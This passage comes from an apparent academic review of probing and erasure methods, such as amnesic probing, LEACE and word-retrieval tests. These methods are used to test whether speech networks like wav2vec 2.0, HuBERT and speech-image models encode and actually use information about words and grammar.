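A probe can also pass a test of grammar by recognising individual words. For example, if it recognises "the", it can label the word as an article even if the network doesn't encode parts of speech. In *Wave to Syntax* (2023), Shen, Alishahi and colleagues controlled for this with a bag of words.

In one of their tests, a regression predicted the depth of the sentence's syntax tree from the average of all frames. Nested clauses make the tree deeper. A bag of words can predict some of this depth, because words like "which" and "that" often introduce such clauses. The regression predicted tree depth best from the speech networks' middle to deep layers. With the middle layers, it did better than the bag of words once the researchers added the number of words as an input. In a second test, the researchers compared the shapes of syntax trees after removing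 the words from them. They concluded from the two tests that most of the grammatical information in these networks is tied to the words themselves.

Comparing the accuracy of two probes can't show how much each property contributes to a vector. In the 12-layer wav2vec 2.0, probes decoded speaker identity with 94.5% accuracy at its best layer and phonemes with 70.3%, averaged equally over the classes. The two tasks differ in difficulty, so this gap doesn't show that the network encodes speakers more strongly. The 2026 encoding probe of Shen and colleagues predicts a layer's vectors from properties of the speech, so the contributions of all these properties can be compared on one scale.

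They described each frame by five groups of features:

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Acoustics | 25 measurements, such as pitch and loudness |
| Phonemes | the probability of each phoneme at that moment |
| Speaker | one number per speaker, 1 for the current one and 0 for the rest |
| Words | a fastText vector with 100 numbers |
| Grammar | part of speech, role in the sentence, depth in the syntax tree, position of the word, length of the sentence |

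The unexplained variance rose when Shen and colleagues removed either the words or the grammar, in wav2vec 2.0 with and without fine-tuning for transcription and in the text network BERT. It rose more without the words than without the grammar, and both effects were larger in BERT than in the speech networks. Removing the grammar would have left the unexplained variance unchanged if grammar contributed nothing beyond the words, so they reject the idea that grammar is decodable from speech networks only because words are.

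The size of the two contributions is less certain. Word vectors have many more dimensions than most of the other groups, which gives a regression more predictors to fit with. When the researchers compressed the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the contribution of words fell to about 57% of its original size, and with 10 numbers to about 29%. Comparing the same group across networks is therefore safer than comparing two groups within one network.

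The "words" and "grammar" features also cover more than their labels suggest. The phoneme features describe only the current moment, but a frame also contains traces of the surrounding sounds. FastText vectors differ from word to word, so they could account for some of those traces and make the lexical contribution look larger. The grammar group includes the word's position and the sentence's length, which a network could encode without any knowledge of syntax. Removing these two features separately would show how much of the group's contribution is grammatical.

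De Heer Kloots and colleagues ran a related check when testing whether distances between word vectors reflect the links in a sentence's syntax tree. Neighbouring words are often linked, so a network could score well by encoding only which words are adjacent. They therefore also scored a structure that links each word to the next, and concluded that their measure reflects some syntax as well as word order.

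Phonemes can still be decoded from the top layers of the speaker-identification network, although they add almost nothing to the reconstruction of the vectors. After fine-tuning for transcription, speakers can still be decoded from the top layers but contribute very little to the reconstruction.

Decodability and contribution can differ because a classifier's accuracy depends on how reliable a difference is, not how large it is. If phonemes accounted for 0.5% of the variance in a layer, along directions where almost nothing else varies, removing them from the encoding probe would raise the unexplained variance by only 0.005. A linear classifier could still identify nearly every phoneme by giving those directions large weights.

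The same could be true of words after residualization. Huo and Dunbar's accuracies show that a probe can find word information after phoneme information is removed, but not how much of the remaining vector that word information makes up. An encoding probe could measure this if its features included the neighbouring phonemes as well as the current one. The part of the vector that only the words explained would be a better estimate of how much the network encodes about a word beyond its sounds.

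## Tests of whether a network uses the words a probe finds

An encoding probe can show how well words account for a layer's vectors, but not whether the network uses information about words. A speech-image model selects a photograph by comparing its utterance embedding with the vector of each photograph. Researchers train the word-presence probe after the encoder is finished, and the probe has no effect on which photograph is selected. To find out whether the encoder uses words, they have to examine which photographs the model selects.

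### Encoded without being needed

Belinkov objects that researchers train the encoder and the probe for different tasks, so a probe scores the same whether or not later layers use the word. Suppose one dimension of layer 2 is 1 for captions with "brown" and 0 for all others, but layer 3 gives that dimension a weight of zero. A probe on layer 2 detects "brown" perfectly, but the network's output cannot depend on that dimension.

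Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that text networks encode properties that don't help with their task. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For one version, they kept only sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In one of the networks, a probe for tense then scored 82.8%, compared with 82.9% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. Guessing would score 50%.

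Much of this came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. With random word vectors instead, the two scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, but were still nearly equal and above chance.

In a simpler experiment, Ravichander and colleagues had a network judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at a random place in half of the strings. The "c" had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less information about the "c", so networks may retain it partly because they have spare capacity.

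Speech-image models probably encode some things in this incidental way too. In 2017, Chrupała and colleagues predicted a caption's length from their networks' recurrent layers, although length does little to identify a photograph. To measure the effect for words, researchers could add a spoken "please" to a random half of the training captions. The word would be unrelated to the picture, so a probe's AUC for "please" would show how high a word-presence score can be for a word the encoder does not need.

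However, in at least one case, a probe found something the network used. Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural to adjust the internal states of a text network. The network then did better on sentences that test whether verbs agree with their subjects.

### When a probe finds nothing

A low score isn't conclusive either. The premise of Adi and colleagues applies only when no classifier can learn the property, but in practice researchers try just one or two kinds. Suppose captions with "dog" are split equally between the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and captions without it are split equally between (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A linear probe has an AUC of 0.5 whatever its weights, but the next layer could still detect "dog" by checking whether the two numbers have the same sign.

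In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues found evidence of something similar in the text network BERT. They edited one layer so that a linear classifier could no longer predict a word's part of speech from its vector, ran the rest of the network, and trained new probes on the later layers. When they edited one of the first seven layers, the later probes came within 6 to 13 percentage points of their normal accuracy. The edited layer must therefore have kept enough information to work out the part of speech. Some of that information may have been in the vectors of neighbouring words, because each probe received only one word's vector at a time.

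Word-presence probes can also fail simply because they average over too many frames or have too few training captions. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one, but this holds only if the probe could have detected the information in the form the next layer uses.

The utterance embedding of a speech-image model comes closest to meeting this condition. For vectors of length 1, the cosine similarity between a caption c and a photograph i is Σ_k c_k i_k, which is linear in the caption embedding. If a word changes the average score of any photograph, a linear probe can in principle detect that word. This is not guaranteed for layer 2, because its output passes through further gates before it affects the match.

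### One word as the whole query

A more direct test is to play a single word to the network and see which photographs it ranks highest. *Word Recognition, Competition, and Activation in a Model of Visually Grounded Speech* (Havard, Chevrot and Besacier, 2019) applied this test to a network much like the COCO network of Chrupała and colleagues. The network was trained on 113,287 photographs with five synthetic spoken captions each, and its training included no isolated words.

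The test words were the names of the 80 kinds of object labelled in COCO's photographs, spoken by the same speech synthesiser. For each word, Havard and colleagues took the ten photographs closest to its embedding, out of 5,000, and calculated the share that showed the object, called the precision at 10. It was at least 0.8 for 40 of the 80 words.

Unlike a probing score, this measurement uses the network's own output and needs no classifier trained on word labels. To respond correctly to "zebra" alone, the network must have learned to connect that stretch of sound with zebras, even though the word occurred only inside sentences during training. Havard and colleagues conclude that the network had implicitly divided the captions into parts.

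Words that occurred more often in the captions had higher precision (a rank correlation of 0.55). Precision was also somewhat higher for words naming larger objects, and lower for words naming objects that usually appear among many others. The number of syllables made no difference.

The test shows that a word can determine the network's choice. It doesn't show which layer makes this possible, or how much the network relies on the same word in a full caption, where "stripes" and "grass" might be enough to find the zebra.

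### Cutting words short

Havard and colleagues borrowed a second test from research on human listeners. In a gating experiment, people hear longer and longer pieces of a word until they recognise it. The researchers removed frames from either the start or the end of each word and measured precision at every step.

Precision was 1 for the whole word "giraffe". Removing the first phoneme, the "j" sound, took it to 0, although three of the four phonemes remained. With cuts from the end instead, precision stayed at 1 down to the first two phonemes, roughly "jer", and fell to 0 once the cut reached into the second. Averaged over all 80 words, precision also dropped quickly when the start was missing and more slowly when the end was missing.

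The network is therefore not responding to overall resemblance, since "-iraffe" sounds more like "giraffe" than "jer" does. But the unit it has learned may be shorter than the dictionary word. Havard and colleagues point out that the captions have a small vocabulary in which few words overlap, so the start of a word is usually enough to identify it. A word-presence probe could not reveal this, because it would score equally well on a network that had learned "giraffe" and on one that had learned "jer", as long as few other words in the captions began with "jer".

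The unit can also be longer or shorter than a single word. As the researchers cut more and more from the start of "baseball bat", precision started at about 0.6, fell to 0 when "-all bat" was left, then rose to 0.9 for "bat" alone. Both "baseball bat" and "bat" evidently lead to the same photographs, as do "fire hydrant" and "hydrant". The drop to 0 is harder to explain, because "-all bat" contains all of "bat". Perhaps the network can use what follows only after a familiar beginning, as with "giraffe".

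A word's embedding also forms in jumps. Havard and colleagues added one frame of the word at a time and compared the embedding after each addition with the final one. They counted a jump when the smoothed cosine similarity rose by more than 0.025 in one step. The trained network averaged 1.35 jumps per word, compared with 0.1 for a network with random weights. For "giraffe", the jump came at the transition from the second phoneme to the third, and the embedding changed little over the rest of the word.

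### Words that begin alike

Many theories of human listening hold that the first sounds of a word activate every word that begins with them, and that these candidates then compete. Havard and colleagues tested this with 29 pairs of words that start with the same phoneme, each appearing at least 400 times in the training captions. They played the longer word frame by frame, took the 50 closest photographs at each step, and counted how many had a caption with either word.

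During the first part of "meter", the network retrieved photographs whose captions mention "meat". Once the final vowel began, photographs with "meter" in their captions replaced them. With "player", photographs with "plate" also came first, but many of them remained after the whole word had been played. The two candidate words became active one after the other, not together as in theories of human listening.

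The "plate" result could also arise because captions of baseball games often mention both a player and home plate. A network that recognised "player" perfectly would still retrieve photographs with "plate" in a caption. Counting what the photographs show, instead of what their captions mention, would distinguish lingering competition between the two words from the two things appearing in the same scene.

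### Real speech

Synthetic speech in one voice makes the task easier. Two later studies used human speech and networks trained on Flickr8k:

| Study | Spoken words in the test | Number of words | Median precision at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Havard and colleagues | synthetic | 80 | 0.8 |
| Scholten and colleagues | cut from captions | 49 | 0.4 |
| Merkx and colleagues, 2022 | recorded singly | 50 nouns, in the singular | 0.6 |

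The type of speech is only one reason for the differences. The COCO network was trained on far more photographs than the Flickr8k networks. Its test set also had 5,000 photographs instead of at most 1,000, so there were usually more correct ones to fill the top ten results. Scholten and colleagues counted a photograph as correct only if a caption mentioned the word, so a photograph that showed the object counted as wrong if no caption mentioned it.

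The researchers took 50 recordings of each word from the test captions. Precision was lower for fast speech and higher for words that were frequent in the training captions. Four of the 49 words had a precision near zero. When they played the words one phoneme at a time, the largest gain came after 30% to 40% of the phonemes, so this network also recognised many words before they ended.

In the more careful 2022 study, Merkx and colleagues asked two new speakers to read 50 nouns and 50 verbs aloud, one word at a time, and labelled by hand what each of the 1,000 test photographs shows. They trained the network 20 times from different random weights and compared the results with two baselines. For singular nouns, the trained networks had an average precision of 0.52. Untrained networks with random weights had 0.14, and always returning the ten photographs that show the most of the 50 things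 the nouns name would give 0.28.

Verbs did much worse. Their basic forms averaged 0.19, no better than always returning the same ten photographs, and their "-ing" forms reached 0.25. Several of the verbs that worked well, such as "surfing" and "skiing", go with a particular object. The photograph branch relies on a network trained to recognise objects, which may explain why verbs did worse than nouns. If the 2019 word-presence probe detected verbs about as well as nouns, verbs would be good candidates for words that an encoder represents but hardly uses to choose photographs.

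Some of the wrong results were related in meaning to the word. "River" retrieved lakes and the sea but never a river. Other failures are puzzling, since "ball" failed in one version of the network even though "basketball" had a precision of 0.8.

Plurals test whether a single phoneme affects the network's choice of photographs. More than one of the object appeared in 43% of the correct photographs for singular nouns and 49% of those for plural nouns. Just before the final "s" of the plural, the share was 45%. The "s" therefore shifts the network's choice slightly toward photographs showing more than one of the object.

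Both studies of real speech found that precision was lower when more words in the captions shared the sounds heard so far. This fits the idea that words compete, and it does not depend on a few chosen word pairs. Merkx and colleagues also made the network replace its frame vectors with entries from a fixed list of codes, which they expected to help it form separate words. This change did not improve recognition overall, and the network needed to hear more of each word.

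### Removing a property from a layer

Retrieval tests treat the network as a whole. To learn whether it uses what a probe finds in one particular layer, researchers have to change that layer and watch the output. Elazar and colleagues call their version amnesic probing:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the layer.
2. Remove from every vector the directions that the probe uses.
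3. Train a new probe on what is left and repeat, until linear probes do no better than always giving the most common answer.
4. Pass the edited vectors through the rest of the unchanged network and measure how well it does its own task.
5. Remove the same number of random directions instead and compare.

The last step is necessary because any damage to the vectors can hurt performance. Residualization, as Huo and Dunbar used it, stops before step 4 because it changes only the probe's input.

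The table shows the effect of editing BERT's last layer. Before the edit, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly because they were visible in its input.

| Property | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Directions removed | Words correct after removal (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
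| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could detect the start and end of a phrase with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, but removing this information did not harm BERT, which may have used it in an earlier layer. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the damage caused by removing the property, though six cases are too few to establish that in general.

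Elazar and colleagues also removed information about coarse parts of speech from earlier layers of BERT. Probes could identify these parts of speech with over 80% accuracy in every layer, but removing the information did by far the most damage at layer 11, where word prediction accuracy fell by 41 percentage points. Layers with similar probing accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how much their information matters.

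The size of these effects depends heavily on the removal method. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves very little information of any kind. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the tests. With the original method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the chosen ones in two of the three, so those results don't show whether BERT uses the information. LEACE removed only 45 directions for detailed parts of speech, and word prediction accuracy fell to 71.0%, compared with 94.0% after removing 45 random directions.

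LEACE, the more precise method, also gave smaller effects. For coarse parts of speech, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 90.2% with LEACE, but to 73.0% when Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used the original method. Most of the drop in the original experiment probably came from removing other information.

### Interventions on speech networks

Only a few researchers have tried anything similar on speech. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, removed phoneme and speaker information from HuBERT's vectors. They could confine phoneme information to a small set of directions without disturbing speaker information, but they found no small set that held all the information about new speakers. They measured the effect of each removal with further probes rather than with HuBERT's own predictions.

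Two of their results matter for anyone who wants to erase a word. In BERT, they found one set of directions from a classifier's weights and another with LEACE. Either set was enough to predict a person's gender or profession, but after they removed the classifier's set, a new probe could still find much of the information elsewhere. There may therefore be no single direction for the word "dog". LEACE also left some information in recordings it had not been fitted on, although its guarantee holds for the data it was fitted on.

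*ACES* (2026) measured a network's own output after removing the directions that distinguish accents. The network was a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned for transcription, and the directions were removed while it was transcribing. This did not reduce the differences in performance between accents. Either the errors do not depend on those directions, or enough information about accent remains elsewhere to cause them.

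Mohebbi and colleagues came closest to testing the use of words, using French homophones. They first measured how much "les" contributes to the frames of "livres" by setting the contribution of "les" to zero inside one layer and checking how far those frames changed. They then replaced "les" with silence in the recording and measured each recogniser's confidence in the correct spelling.

In the wav2vec 2.0 models, confidence dropped sharply. In Whisper it barely changed, as long as the decoder still had access to the written article it had produced earlier. When Mohebbi and colleagues hid the written article instead, confidence fell. Yet probes could predict whether the ambiguous word was singular or plural from its frames in Whisper's encoder, and did so better in higher layers. This is the clearest case in speech of information that a probe can find but the network does not seem to need,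 at least while the text is available as an easier source. However, silencing a word is an imprecise test because it also removes the speaker's voice and rhythm at that point.

| Study | What the researchers removed | Where | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huo and Dunbar | phonemes | a layer's vectors | probes for words and phonemes; clusters |
| Naowarat and colleagues | phonemes, speakers | a layer's vectors | probes |
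| *ACES* | accent | a layer, during transcription | the recogniser's performance |
| Mohebbi and colleagues | the cue to singular or plural | the recording or the decoder's text | the recogniser's confidence |

None of these experiments erases a word's presence from a layer and then measures the network's output, and no one appears to have published one that does. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) used this method on networks for brain recordings. It erased a property at one layer, ran the remaining layers unchanged, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from random erasure.

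### An erasure experiment for word presence

Speech-image models suit such an experiment well because it can test whether their choice of image depends on a word. The design below is a proposal for the 2019 encoder of Merkx and colleagues. In the network of Havard and colleagues, the embedding also draws directly on layer 1, so information about a word erased at layer 3 could still reach the embedding.

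The first step is to find choices that the network needs the word to get right. For "a brown dog runs across the sand", a researcher would pair the right photograph with one that fits every word except "dog", such as a brown horse running on a beach. Silencing "dog" in the recording should make the network choose the right photograph less often. If it doesn't, the pair isn't suitable for the test.

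The next step is to erase the word. Let m₁ be the average pooled vector of captions with "dog" and m₀ that of captions without it, with δ = m₁ − m₀. For a yes-or-no property, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE removes at most one direction. Its formula then reduces to

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁺(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁺δ],

where μ is the average of all captions, Σ is their covariance and Σ⁺ is its (pseudo)inverse. The fraction measures how strongly x points towards "dog", after allowing for how much the vectors vary in each direction. Subtracting that multiple of δ gives captions with and without "dog" the same average.

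The next layer needs frames rather than a pooled vector. Applying r to every frame changes their plain average exactly as applying r to the average would, so the researcher can edit the frames and run the remaining layers. Using r doesn't require knowing whether a test caption contains the word, unlike subtracting known labels, which *LEACE* shows to be a regression residual plus a constant.

If A is the share of pairs in which the network prefers the right photograph, and A_l the share after erasing the word at layer l, the effect is

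Δ_l = A − A_l.

Suppose A is 0.85 and falls to 0.55 when the researcher silences "dog". If erasing the word's direction at layer 2 lowers A to 0.60, that one direction accounts for most of what the word contributes. If A stays at 0.84, the network may not use the direction, or it may have a second copy of the information. If a probe on layer 3 still detects "dog", another copy probably survived.

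Removing a random direction is too weak a control. In a 2,048-dimensional space, a random direction carries on average about 0.05% of the variation, so removing it would do almost nothing. In the BERT experiments, removing even 45 random directions made hardly any difference. A fairer control is to erase the direction for another word with similar frequency and variation, such as "snow". Erasing "snow" should not affect choices between dogs and horses, and erasing "dog" should not affect captions about skiing.

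The researcher would also have to check that the erasure worked on captions not used to estimate δ. Word-presence studies usually report AUC, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* warns that a linear score can still be informative by that measure when the averages are equal. So a probe might still rank captions with "dog" above others after the erasure.

Scenes are a greater difficulty because the direction δ for "sand" would largely encode beaches, so erasing it would affect much more than that one word. Estimating δ from captions of the same photograph would make a drop in A better evidence that the network uses the word itself.

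The opposite edit would strengthen the evidence from erasure. If the network uses the direction δ to represent "dog", adding δ to the frames of "a brown horse runs across the sand" should move photographs of dogs up the ranking. A network could pass the erasure test merely because the edit pushed its vectors into an unfamiliar range, but such damage would be unlikely to raise photographs of dogs in particular.

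At the utterance embedding, the researcher doesn't need erasure. Moving a caption's embedding along δ, the word's direction, changes the score of photograph i in proportion to δ · i, apart from a rescaling that leaves the ranking unchanged. If δ · i is higher for photographs of dogs than for others, the direction for "dog" helps to find them. If δ · i is the same for every photograph, the direction cannot affect which photograph is chosen, however well a probe reads the word from it.

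The 50 nouns from 2022 would make good test words because they are frequent enough to estimate a direction from, and Merkx and colleagues have already labelled which test photographs show them. Comparing Δ_l with the probe's AUC at each layer would show whether the network also depends on words most at layer 2, where the AUC peaks.

To test whether wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT uses a word's direction, a researcher could erase it at a middle layer and see whether the network gets worse at predicting hidden frames inside that word. Some frames would have to stay hidden during the test, as they are in training. In BERT, erasing coarse part-of-speech information had the largest effect around layer 3 and at layer 12 when the words were hidden, but at layer 11 when the network could see them.
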